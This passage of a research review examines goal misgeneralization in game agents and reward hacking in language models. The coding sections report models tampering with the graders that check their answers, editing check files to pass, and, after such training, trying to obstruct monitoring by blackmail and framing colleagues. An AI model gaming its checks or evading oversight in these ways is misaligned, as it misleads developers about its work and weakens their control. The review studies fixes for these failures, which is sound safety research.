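Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different kind of variation. They placed the coin at random between a set starting point, say 80% of the way along the level, and the far right. A starting point of 100% gives the ordinary game. They picked the coin's horizontal position in steps of 10% of the level's length and dropped it there until it landed on something solid. They then tested each agent on several ranges, including the whole level.

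The set-up differed from the earlier one in most other respects. They used the V-MPO algorithm, a network with memory, and about 100 million training levels instead of 100,000. They averaged their results over 10 training runs that differed only in their random seeds. From each run they took the version of the agent with the highest average reward and evaluated it for 1,000 episodes on levels that had not appeared in training.

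Unlike the agent trained with the coin at the end, an agent trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to fetch coins wherever they were. If coins were literally sampled in steps of 10%, this agent had seen them at only three horizontal positions, at 80%, 90% and 100% of the level's length. It still went for coins in the first half of a level, where it had never seen one during training.

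The replication is stronger evidence of a changed goal than the sweep by Langosco and colleagues, at least in one respect. In the sweep, the rare moved coins could be at any reachable spot, so the agent had a chance to practise everything in the test. The replication tested coin positions beyond those used in training, and the agent's behaviour still fitted "get the coin". It also shows that the repair does not depend on one algorithm or one network.

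One experiment varies the fraction of levels with a moved coin, which determines how often the agent loses reward by following its proxy. The other varies the range of coin positions, which determines which proxies can ever lead the agent to lose reward. If coins were always in the last fifth of the level, an agent that runs there and only then looks for the coin would earn full reward in every training level, however many there were. If 2% of levels had coins at any reachable spot, the same agent would lose reward, but rarely.

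According to the theory, Shah and colleagues' agents could have learned "go to the last fifth, then find the coin", because their training levels did not distinguish this goal from the intended one. They learned the intended goal anyway, so inductive bias must have favored it. Once the coin's position varied even slightly, following the coin was apparently easier to learn than a rule that combined the coin with a region of the level.

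That tendency helped in CoinRun, but experimenters cannot count on it. In a maze game with cheese in place of the coin, Langosco and colleagues found that agents kept using location as a proxy until the range of cheese positions was quite large.

The main weakness of such repairs, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, is that designers have to anticipate the relevant variety before deployment. To cover the full range of positions, designers have to know everywhere the coin might appear, but they can vary its position in only a small share of levels. A narrow range requires less foresight about the extremes, provided that the agent extrapolates correctly. Neither experiment combined a small share of levels with a narrow range of positions, so it isn't known whether the two advantages can be combined.

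### Moved coins without rewards

In both experiments, the agents saw moved coins and received rewards for collecting them. The 2023 paper *CoinRun* tried to separate the two with its ACE agent (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), which got no rewards from the game in the levels with moved coins.

Two of the paper's authors, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, worked at the company Aligned AI, and the paper describes ACE as a proprietary algorithm. They therefore had a commercial interest in a good result. The paper also doesn't explain how the algorithm generates its candidate rewards, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiment from the text alone.

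The ACE team first trained a standard agent with the set-up of Langosco and colleagues, on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps with the coin at the far right. When they tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, it collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple script they wrote for comparison, which moves right and jumps at random, collected the coin in 55.50%. They attribute most or all of the difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since it did not seek out coins. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

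The ACE agent started from the same kind of training. It then explored 50 levels with moved coins, mostly by moving right, and stored the images from the first 50 steps of each. The algorithm compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded situations from the original training to produce its two candidate reward functions, one that pays for being at the right-hand end and one that pays for getting the coin. The team then tested two ways of using them:

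| Agent | What it pursued in the moved-coin levels | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Right-moving script | nothing, it moved right and jumped at random | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | what it had learned from far-right coins | 59.13% |
| "Prudent" ACE agent | the average of the two candidate rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE agent with human choice | the coin reward, which a person picked from two images | 71.70% |

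After a person picked the coin reward, the ACE agent trained on levels with moved coins for another 100,000 steps, or 0.05% of the original training time, using its own estimate of that reward. This is some evidence that the standard agent already had most of the skills it needed and could learn to use them to get the coin with a little tuning.

The standard agent failed to get the coin in about 41% of levels, and the final agent in about 28%. The ACE team describes the final result as more than four times better because it compares how far each agent beat the right-moving script (16.20 percentage points against 3.63). With 50,000 test levels, the improvement is too large to be luck in the choice of levels, but it is far from a full fix. The paper gives one figure per agent and no spread over repeated training runs.

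The prudent agent did about 6 percentage points better than the standard agent, even though it got no reward from the game in the new levels and no answer from a person. Seeing levels with moved coins therefore helped even without rewards. A person's choice between the two candidates added about 6 points more.

The ACE agent did train on rewards in the new levels, though it estimated those rewards itself, so the separation isn't perfectly clean. A useful comparison would have been an agent trained for the same 100,000 steps on the same levels with the game's true reward. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the final agent still missed 28% of coins because its estimated reward was inaccurate or because the extra training was short.

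### The reward nobody changed

Langosco et al. and Shah et al. gave every agent in their sweeps the same reward function, so differences in the reward function can't explain why some agents fetched the coin and others ran past it. The intervention worked by changing the rewards agents received in training, because running past a moved coin earned no reward.

This is good evidence that the original reward function was adequate. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that a system can have both a badly specified goal and goal misgeneralization. In CoinRun, however, agents learned the intended goal with the same reward once the coin's position varied in training, so a faulty reward explains little of the original failure.

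Neither sweep tested a different reward, so they do not show that changing the reward would have failed. No published study seems to have retrained CoinRun agents with a different reward function on the standard levels. ACE comes closest, but it changed the levels as well as the source of the reward.

A direct test would be easy to run. With every coin at the far right, the theory predicts that a penalty for reaching the wall without the coin would change nothing, because it would never apply. Raising the coin's value from 10 to 50 should also do little, especially in the set-up of Langosco and colleagues, whose training code rescales rewards to a standard size.

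With 2% of coins moved, a larger reward for collecting the moved coins could help, as in the two-ended game. But the agent would still see each kind of moved coin just as rarely, and extra reward does not make up for missing practice. An experimenter could also repeat the sweep while rewarding the agent for reaching the far wall instead of the coin. If the theory is right, those agents would keep running right whatever share of the coins is moved.

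## Other experiments that change the training levels

In CoinRun, agents learned the intended goal after a small change to the training levels. Experiments in other games mostly show that such a change can work, but the size needed varies a lot. In some games, the share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from the unintended one had to be about five times the share that worked in CoinRun. Two newer training methods needed a far smaller share because they search for those levels and repeat them.

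### Three earlier cases

Langosco and colleagues ran a companion experiment to their CoinRun sweep, using mazes where a mouse earns reward for reaching a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the agent went to that corner at test time and ignored cheese elsewhere. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and gradually enlarged the region from size 1 to size 16. Agents did better on mazes with the cheese placed anywhere as the training region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

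This surprised the experimenters, because going straight to the corner had stopped being a perfect strategy long before. If the size is the side of a square, a region of size 4 has 16 positions, only one of which is the corner. But an agent can still go to the corner region and then look for the cheese. This policy is close to the old proxy, and it loses no reward in any training level because the cheese is always in that region.

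The same was true of the CoinRun agents that trained with coins in the last fifth of the level, but they did learn to fetch coins anywhere. The layout of the levels may explain the difference. An agent that only grabs nearby coins will still collect coins all along a CoinRun level, because it runs past them. In a maze, the same habit helps only if the cheese lies near the route to the corner. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

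In the maze and CoinRun, the proxy began as a perfect stand-in for the goal, but Langosco and colleagues also built a game, Keys and Chests, in which it never was. The agent earns reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so almost any key was worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen.

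Picking up keys earned no reward in training. The agent had learned a looser goal, roughly "collect as many keys as possible and open chests along the way". Langosco and colleagues suggest that this goal was easier to learn because keys turn up more often than rewards do. They didn't retrain the agent on a mix of levels, so their experiment doesn't test whether that would fix the failure.

Shah and colleagues produced a failure and then removed it by changing only the length of the game. In their Monster Gridworld, the agent moves on a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. Collecting an apple gives a reward of 1, and colliding with a monster gives −1 unless the agent carries a shield, in which case the shield and the monster both disappear. A good player collects shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone.

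In one gridworld experiment, agents trained on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps were all tested on 200-step episodes. Some monsters almost always survive the first 25 steps, so the agent trained on 25-step episodes rarely encountered a grid without them. In testing, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and gathered fewer apples than the agent trained on 200 steps. The agent trained on 100 steps behaved almost identically to the 200-step agent. All three had the same reward function and the same kind of starting grid, but longer episodes changed which situations came up in training, so this is a distribution intervention.

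More training on short episodes would probably not have helped, since each agent trained for at least 3 billion steps and its performance had levelled off. The short-episode agent had received some evidence about its goal, because it earned reward for apples and never for shields. But preferring shields reduced its reward by almost nothing in the situations it met, so training did little to correct the preference.

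### Measuring the share that training needs

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied how rare the distinguishing levels were, which none of the experiments above did. They used three small games adapted from the mazes and the key game of Langosco and colleagues. In each game, a mouse moves for at most 128 steps around a 13-by-13 grid with random walls.

| Game | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share that random sampling needed |
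|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | go to the top left corner | cheese in the corner | cheese at a random spot | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | go to the dish | cheese on the dish | cheese and dish at separate random spots | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | about 10% |

Agents trained on mixes of the two kinds of level, with distinguishing levels making up 0.001% to 10% of the mix, or 0% or 100% for comparison. All agents were tested only on distinguishing levels. The baseline was domain randomization, which draws fresh levels at random from a fixed mix. The reward function was the same in every run of a given game.

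At shares below those in the table, agents trained by random sampling still played the ordinary levels well. On the distinguishing levels they earned little true reward but scored well on the proxy goal, such as reaching the corner, so their low true reward came from pursuing the wrong goal rather than from a lack of skill.

If each training batch holds one level for each of the 256 parallel copies of the game, a run of 200 million steps covers about 1.6 million levels. At a share of 1%, the mouse in Cheese in the Corner would have trained on nearly 16,000 levels with the cheese at a random spot, and it still went for the corner. In CoinRun, about 2,000 levels with moved coins were enough, although those agents played the same levels many times.

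The true shares of distinguishing levels were also slightly lower than the nominal ones. Walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 7% of the randomly generated distinguishing levels, and the cheese occasionally landed in the corner by chance. Neither kind of level provides evidence against the proxy.

Part of the reason one game needs ten times the share of another may be that the agent loses less reward by following the proxy. In Cheese on a Dish, touching the dish ends the episode, so a mouse that goes there first loses the whole reward. In Cheese in the Corner, a mouse can visit the corner and still fetch the cheese afterwards. In Keys and Chests, hoarding mostly wastes time. With the experimenters' discount factor of 0.999, a 30-step detour for useless keys lowers the value of the next chest by about 3%, and the mouse loses a chest only if time runs out. When the loss per level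 is smaller, it takes more levels to add up to something that training will correct, as Theorem 1 and its proof suggest. This is an inference from the rules of the games, and the experimenters didn't test it.

The experimenters did test how the results depend on the way the network sees the maze. The network receives the maze as a stack of grids. In the main experiment, six grids marked the position of the dish and only one marked the cheese, to make the dish easier to learn from. When a single grid marked the dish, random sampling was fairly robust even at small shares. With the extra grids, it failed much more often. The 1% in the table therefore depends as much on how the dish was represented as on the game itself, and the 2% from CoinRun probably has the same limitation.

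Longer training only partly made up for having few distinguishing levels. In Cheese on a Dish, the experimenters extended random sampling from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. When 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, the agent gradually stopped misgeneralizing. At lower shares, the extra steps helped less and less, and even the longest runs didn't match what most of the adaptive methods achieved in 200 million steps.

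### Finding rare levels and repeating them

The adaptive methods are attempts to approximate the regret-seeking adversary of Theorem 2. Neither is told what the proxy is. Both keep a store of 4,096 levels in which the current agent's regret appears to be high. The simpler one, a version of prioritized level replay, repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a batch of new levels from the ordinary training mix, have the agent play them without learning from them, and estimate its regret in each.
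2. Put the levels with the highest estimated regret in the store, in place of those with the lowest.
3. Draw a batch from the store, with a preference for high regret, train the agent on it and update the estimates.

If 0.1% of new levels are distinguishing, a batch of 256 contains at least one about 23% of the time. Random sampling would train on that level once and discard it. Level replay keeps it because a mouse that sits in the corner while the cheese is elsewhere earns nothing, so its regret is close to the maximum. In an ordinary level, the same mouse has almost no regret. Level replay therefore repeats the rare level in later batches until the mouse learns to fetch the cheese and its regret falls.

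The other method, ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), adds a step after each round of training. It makes 12 random changes to each level the agent has just trained on, estimates the regret in the edited copies, and stores the promising ones. In the main experiments, an edit could add or remove a wall or move the mouse's starting point, but in the cheese games it could not move the cheese or the dish. So ACCEL couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but it could produce many distinguishing levels from one that already had the cheese away from the corner.

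Both methods need an estimate of regret, and the experiments used two estimators. The first, which works in any game, subtracts the agent's current average score in a level from the highest score it has ever achieved there. The second solves each level exactly with a graph algorithm, as a stand-in for better estimators that may be developed.

In Cheese in the Corner, every combination of method and estimator worked at a share of 1%, a tenth of what random sampling needed, and some worked at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three games at every share above zero, down to 0.001%. By the same arithmetic as before, 0.001% is roughly 16 distinguishing levels among 1.6 million newly generated ones in the cheese games. Level replay with the rougher estimate was the least robust of the adaptive combinations.

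The comparison slightly favors the adaptive methods. Every agent got the same number of training steps, but for each batch of levels they trained on, the adaptive methods also played about two more just to estimate regret, which doubled the running time in the cheese games. This extra play doesn't explain the result, since random sampling still did worse at low shares in Cheese on a Dish even with more than seven times the training.

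In one variant of ACCEL, the last edit reset the cheese's position according to the original mix of levels. When distinguishing levels made up 0.1% of that mix, an edited copy of one nearly always had the cheese back in the corner. This variant did worse than the main version, which kept the cheese in place, so copying rare levels helps more than only storing them.

An adversary that selected levels for low scores instead of high regret failed completely, as expected from the theory. In Cheese in the Corner, unsolvable levels made up about 80% of its store in most runs, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. The agents learned so little that they failed on the ordinary levels too.

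The experimenters also tested one trained agent per setting with the cheese in each of 122 positions in a single maze. Some agents that did well overall failed to fetch the cheese from certain positions. In another experiment, they restricted the cheese in distinguishing levels to a square region around the corner, much as in the older maze sweep. Agents trained with random sampling scored poorly whatever the size of the region, while those trained with the adaptive methods sometimes learned to find the cheese anywhere.

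### When the regret estimate is biased

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the rougher estimate did worse than random sampling. The estimate treats the agent's best past score in a level as the best score possible there. If the agent has never played a level well, the estimate is too low, and the level appears mastered even though the agent still has a lot to learn from it.

In an invented example, a distinguishing level has ten keys and three chests, and a good player would score almost 3. The mouse chases keys and always opens exactly one chest, so its best and average scores are both 1. Its estimated regret is therefore zero, while its true regret is almost 2. On an ordinary level with three keys and ten chests, the mouse usually opens two chests and has once opened three, so its estimated regret is about 1. The method picks the ordinary level, where the mouse learns nothing about hoarding.

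Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute the bias to the maze having only three chests. This makes the mouse unlikely to get a high score by luck, and the estimate relies on lucky scores to identify the highest possible score. In this game, the methods that used the rougher estimate didn't select distinguishing levels more often than random sampling did.

ACCEL was hurt more than level replay, probably because it is freer to fill its store with edited copies of levels that look promising, so errors in the regret estimate spread further. ACCEL did well in the same game with exact regret, so the problem was the estimate rather than the idea of seeking high-regret levels.

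An adaptive method therefore needs both a reward that is correct in the rare levels and a rough estimate of how much reward was available there. A program can compute that amount exactly in a maze, but not in most tasks people care about.

### Changing the target between training stages

All the experiments so far kept the reward function the same and tested which levels would correct the agent's behaviour. In May 2026, Brown and Young studied the broader question of how to predict what an agent will pursue in new situations from its whole training history. In their mazes, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the target object and loses 0.1 on every other step. They trained 12 agents on one object each, then retrained copies of these on a second object, for 108 agents in all. They added 190 more training histories, some with a worthless second object in the maze as a distractor. The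 test mazes paired up 24 objects, including some with a colour or shape that no agent had trained on.

In their model, the object scores that predict an agent's choices come from the features of everything it has trained to reach. Without distractors, and if training runs to completion, each stage changes the scores by the rule

$$v_x^{\text{new}} = v_x + k_{xg}\,(v_{\max} - v_g)$$

where $v_x$ is the score of any object $x$, $v_g$ is the score of the trained object before the stage begins, and $v_{\max}$ is the level at which training stops raising it. The factor $k_{xg}$ measures how similar the network finds the two objects. It is 1 for the trained object itself.

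Training changes an agent less when the agent already values the target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the maximum value is 10 and that training on a red cross gives "cross" a value of 7 and "red" a value of 3. The next stage rewards a blue cross, which already scores 7 because it is a cross. If "cross" and "blue" split the remaining 3 points in the same proportion, "cross" rises to 9.1 and "blue" gets 0.9, while "red" stays at 3. An agent trained only on the blue cross would value "blue" at 3. The retrained agent would prefer a red ring to a blue ring, even though its latest training rewarded a blue object.

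Besides the lasting preference for old features, Brown and Young observed the example's other two effects in their trained agents. A feature common to both stages grew stronger and hindered learning of the new one. So if the proxy still earns most of the reward on new levels, retraining a misgeneralizing agent on them will teach it little.

The agents' choices depended on their whole training history. A version of the model that used only the latest training target predicted those choices worse than the full model did. A version that ignored the order of the stages predicted them almost as well as the full model, so the order had a real but fairly small effect.

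These agents preferred shape to colour, but an agent in another maze preferred colour. Langosco and colleagues trained it to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Both groups used PPO and convolutional networks. An experimenter who expects agents to rely on shape, and varies only shape in training, could easily miss a colour proxy.

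Brown and Young varied rewards and levels together. When the target changes from a red cross to a blue ring, the rule for earning reward changes, and so does the content of every maze. In the mazes without distractors, whether the reward changed at all depends on how it is described, because a single rule that rewards reaching any object would have produced exactly the same training rewards in both stages. Adding distractors is the only change that alters the levels but not the reward. Brown and Young used distractors mainly to check that their model, after being fitted to agents trained without them, could predict agents trained with them. The study therefore can't show whether a new reward or new levels would do more to repair an agent.

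Each agent was trained once, with one algorithm and one type of network, for at most two stages. The large number of combinations partly makes up for this, because many agents differ only in the colour or shape they trained on.

### Someone has to supply the levels

Every repair in this group depended on someone being able to produce distinguishing levels. The adaptive methods need fewer of them, but still need some. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues set the share of these levels to zero, the main version of ACCEL failed because it had none to copy. It succeeded only after they let its edits move the cheese to a random spot or swap the numbers of keys and chests. Writing such an edit requires knowing beforehand which feature of the levels to vary.

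They are optimistic that this can be overcome because simulators and learned models of the world can already generate a very wide range of situations. They also expect more capable AI systems to be better at finding or inventing the situations in which an agent goes wrong. That seems plausible for games and robots, but it helps less where nobody thought to put the missing variation in the simulator.

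Shah and colleagues note that designers miss relevant variation even in image recognition. One skin-cancer classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph. They also imagine an AI scheduler, trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, that learns to book restaurants instead of arranging meetings the way its user prefers. Few designers in 2019 would have added a pandemic to its training data.

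An agent that keeps learning after deployment can encounter the distinguishing situations itself, but it may lose reward in the process. Shah and colleagues built a game in which the agent earns 1 for each tree it chops, and trees grow back more slowly when fewer are left. Early on, the agent was so bad at chopping that chopping faster always increased its reward. Once it became good at chopping, it cut down nearly every tree, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees could not grow back once all of them were gone, the agent never recovered.

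## Experiments that change the reward and keep the tasks

In the games above, an agent lost reward by pursuing the wrong goal, at least in the levels that exposed it. In other experiments, the agent misbehaves on its training levels and the reward function gives it a high score for doing so. Training on more levels of the same kind would only strengthen the behaviour, so the obvious fix is a better reward. But the two best-known studies of faulty rewards in games never retrained an agent with a corrected reward, and the language-model studies that did sometimes changed the prompts too, which makes the effect of the reward harder to isolate.

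### The boat that went in circles

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. In 2016, OpenAI included it in an internal benchmark, assuming the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than it could have by completing the course normally.

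The boat earned its high score through behaviour its designers didn't want, in situations it visited repeatedly, so longer training on the same track could only have reinforced that behaviour.

Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for targets as a shaping reward, meaning a reward for steps along the way that makes the final objective easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". In a potential-based scheme, every state $s$ has a value $\Phi(s)$, such as the distance covered along the course, and moving from $s$ to $s'$ earns

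$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. Ignoring discounting, a boat that returns to the state it started from earns exactly zero for the loop, because its gains and losses cancel. With targets that keep reappearing, they don't cancel. Replacing the target points with a progress reward of this kind, plus a prize for finishing, would be a textbook reward intervention.

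OpenAI did not report training the CoastRunners agent with a changed reward. The researchers suggested learning from human demonstrations, adding human feedback, or inferring a sensible reward from many similar games, and thought that a very small amount of feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the reward was faulty, but it didn't test any repairs. Circling scored well because of where the targets were, so training with the same reward on tracks without such a lagoon might have hidden the fault by producing an agent that finished its races.

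### Scoring agents with the reward they did not train on

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied the problem more systematically in four environments: a traffic simulator, a simulated COVID response, insulin dosing for a simulated patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. Across these, they built nine pairs of a true reward, which represents what the designers want, and a proxy reward, which measures it imperfectly. (A proxy reward is a faulty reward function, whereas a proxy goal can arise under a correct one.) They trained each agent on the proxy reward and scored it on both rewards.

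In one traffic task, the true reward depended on commute time, and the proxy used average speed instead. Agents with small networks let a self-driving car merge onto a highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because far more cars were on the highway than on the ramp, but it also raised the average commute time, because the stopped car never completed its trip.

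The true reward dropped in five of the nine pairs, and in four of those the drop was sudden and came with a visible change in behaviour. It did not drop in the remaining four pairs. In Riverraid, for example, Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks also earned more of the game's own points because they passed more checkpoints.

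The traffic result makes it harder to infer from an agent's good behaviour that its reward is good. The small and large agents had the same task and reward function, but only the larger ones exploited the reward. An experimenter who tested only a small network would have had no reason to suspect the reward.

Pan and colleagues show that the learned behaviour is bad by the true reward, but they did not train agents on the true reward for comparison, so they do not show that a corrected reward would have produced better agents. Designers often choose a proxy because the true reward is harder to measure or optimize, so the missing comparison matters.

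*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later used the traffic, pandemic and insulin environments to explain why reasonable designers pick such rewards. A proxy reward usually correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that some ordinary "base" policy visits, such as typical human driving. Training then moves the agent to other states, where the correlation breaks down. The situations an agent encounters can therefore change even when the set of levels is fixed, because its policy determines which parts of each level it reaches.

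One remedy for reward hacking, where a policy exploits a faulty reward at the expense of the true one, keeps the faulty reward but subtracts a penalty when the policy visits a different mix of states and actions than the base policy does. In experiments, this could prevent reward hacking while still improving on the base policy's true reward. The method changes the training objective but not the tasks, and it works without anyone writing down the true reward, though it needs a base policy that already behaves acceptably.

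### Opening and closing a loophole in coding tasks

Most of the evidence on corrected rewards now comes from experiments with language models. Usually, a model writes a program, its reward depends on automatic tests, and a loophole lets some programs pass the tests without solving the problem.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. In one condition, a loophole let the model tamper with the check that graded its answer. The model learned to do so within about 100 training steps. After 200 steps, it hacked 79% of the time on evaluation problems, and in another 14% of cases it solved the problem and tampered with the check anyway. The untrained model and the model trained with the loophole closed both hacked about 0% of the time. The experimenters ran each condition three times with different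 random seeds.

The experimenters closed the loophole and also removed a phrase mentioning the checking function from the prompt, so this was not a pure reward intervention. A model may be less likely to tamper with a function that its prompt doesn't mention, so the prompt change could have contributed to the result.

A cleaner test kept the loophole and the prompt unchanged but subtracted a penalty, equal to the reward for a correct solution, from the reward for every answer that a detector flagged as a hack. With a perfect detector, hacking stayed at about 0%. The model also solved slightly more problems than the one trained without the loophole, which surprised the experimenters.

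With a detector that was right 90% of the time, hacking averaged 15%, and one of the three runs learned to hack. The rewards explain how that can happen. A correct answer earned 3 points, and any properly formatted answer earned 0.5. An undetected hack therefore earned 3.5 and a detected one 0.5, for an average of

$$0.9\times 0.5+0.1\times 3.5=0.8$$

An honest but wrong answer earned 0.5. On a problem the model couldn't solve, hacking still had a higher expected reward, even though the detector caught nine hacks in ten and each caught hack received a penalty of 3. A penalty above about 3.3 would have made hacking worse than an honest wrong answer, but it would also have taken more reward from honest answers that the detector flagged by mistake.

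The team also tried discarding flagged answers from training. Even with a perfect detector, this left hacking at 0.9%, and tampering kept growing in otherwise correct answers, which earned full reward because the detector flagged only answers that failed the real tests. Discarding removes the reward for hacking but, unlike a penalty, does not train the model away from the habits that lead to it.

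### A patched environment and wider misbehaviour

Learning to hack the tests can also affect a model's behaviour outside coding. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, published an open environment that induces both the hacking and the changes outside coding. It has 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so a correct program generally fails and a hack passes. The prompt tells the model about two kinds of loophole. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on it for only 24 steps of four problems each, and the runs that learned to hack were hacking almost 100% of the time by the end.

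They mainly wanted to know whether they could protect a model before reinforcement learning. They trained one version on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then put it through the same reinforcement learning. They did five runs per arm with the ordinary model and four with the document-trained one. As a control, they trained models in a "robust" version of the environment with all the vulnerabilities patched.

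They measured misalignment as the average of ten scores. Eight came from an automated auditor that put the model through 101 scenarios, and a second model graded the conversations. The other two measured how often the model tried to obstruct a planned monitoring system, for instance by blackmail, and how often it framed a colleague for misconduct. The documents alone pushed the monitoring score from about 0 to about 0.9, so the figures without it give a clearer picture of what reinforcement learning did:

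| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | After training with loopholes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.265 | 0.298 |
| Document-trained | 0.298 | 0.432 |

After training in the patched environment, the document-trained model's score rose by only 0.036, to 0.334, compared with a rise of 0.134 with the loopholes open. The ordinary model's score rose by 0.033 with the loopholes open. On the full ten-part score, its patched runs were also less misaligned than its hacking runs. Some runs in the environment with loopholes never learned to hack, and their misalignment did not rise either, which suggests that the hacking itself caused the increase.

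The patch may have changed more than the reward. Jose and Stastny describe the robust environment as the original without its vulnerabilities, but don't say whether they kept the wrong tests or the prompt's hints about loopholes. If they kept the wrong tests and the model couldn't get around them, correct programs would have failed and almost no answer would have earned reward. The model would then have learned very little, and the patched arm would show roughly what happens without training. If they corrected the tests, the model was rewarded for solving problems, but the tasks also changed wherever the prompt displayed the tests. The small rise of 0.036 is consistent with either possibility.

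The study also shows that hacking and wider misbehaviour can need different fixes. In another arm, Jose and Stastny left the loopholes and the reward in place but added a line to the prompt that presented hacking as wanted or acceptable in that training run. The ordinary model still learned to hack, but its misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that never hacked. The added line changed what the model learned from hacking but, unlike a better reward, did not remove the incentive to hack.

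The link between hacking and wider misbehaviour may also depend on the model. *Research note on negated reward hacking* reports no clear connection in a similar experiment with a Qwen3-30B model, though there were only a few runs per group and its author called the results suggestive. Jose and Stastny tested only one model in one environment, so their numbers are better evidence about the effect of the patch in that set-up than about language models in general.

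### When the model already has a tendency to hack

Models differ in how readily they exploit the same faulty reward. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle that requires combining a few numbers to reach a target. The model writes its answer in one file and a second file checks the answer, but the model can edit both. The training reward depends on whether the check passes. The experimenters can also compute whether the answer is right, so they can measure hacking exactly.

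When they trained eight models directly with this faulty reward, only two learned to hack, and the other six got better at the puzzle. They then repeated the experiment, but first taught the models to imitate about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, of which 1.2% happened to be hacks. One of the six models that had not learned to hack, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, now hacked more than 96% of the time after reinforcement learning. The two experiments used the same reward and puzzles and differed only in the imitation training.

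Khalifa and colleagues then corrected the reward for this primed model. A genuine solution earned 1, a failed one 0, and a hack 1 − p, with p set at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Hacking on the puzzles fell below 20%, with larger penalties reducing it more, and the model kept improving at the real task. They also tested it on two other coding benchmarks, where a second model judged which of the solutions that passed the visible tests were hacks. Raising the penalty cut the HumanEval hacking rate from 38% to 15%, and the rate on LeetCode problems fell from 14% to 3%. The lowest HumanEval rate was still about five times the original model's rate of 3%, measured before any of this training.

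The model's history may explain the remaining hacks, but the penalized reward was also faulty. Even at p = 0.75, a hack earned 0.25 and an honest failure earned nothing, so the model still gained by hacking whenever it couldn't solve a puzzle. Setting p to 1 would have removed this incentive, but Khalifa and colleagues chose not to because it requires an exact check of every answer. Without that run, it is unclear how much of the remaining hacking a fully correct reward would have removed.

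The best result came from deleting the hacks from the imitation data and leaving the faulty reward unchanged. Hacking then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than in any other arm.

Training may increase reward hacking even when every answer is judged accurately. In the 2025 experiment *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with one incorrect test and a prompt that encouraged it to pass the tests at any cost. It hacked in 28% of its answers. The researchers kept only the honest answers and trained the model to reproduce them without the encouraging prompt. On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked more often than before. It hacked less when it was trained on honest answers with the prompt left unchanged.

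The researchers attribute much of this to the reasoning that preceded the honest answers. About half of the training examples mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. Training on these examples reinforced that reasoning along with the honest answers. As when Wong and colleagues discarded hacks, the training selected for good outcomes but strengthened something that led toward bad ones.

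The experiment used imitation rather than reinforcement learning, with 146 training examples of one kind of coding task. When a reader asked whether the hacking rate would eventually fall with much longer training, the only evidence offered in reply came from GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high hacking rates. Both hacked less after training on the same honest answers, but still more than after ordinary training. The researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack.

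### Starting again or continuing

An experimenter can apply a corrected reward to a fresh copy of the original model or to one that has already learned to hack. Jose and Stastny's patched arm and Wong and colleagues' closed-loophole arm both started from models that had not yet learned to hack in reinforcement learning. These runs show that hacking doesn't develop under the corrected reward. They don't test whether the correction would stop a model that already hacks, which a developer who discovers hacking late usually wants to know.

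Khalifa and colleagues' penalty experiment falls somewhere in between, because their model had learned from a few examples of hacking but had not yet spent hundreds of steps earning reward for it. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini did start with a strong tendency to hack, which further training on honest answers reduced but did not remove. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that misbehaviour growing out of learned hacking can survive later safety training.

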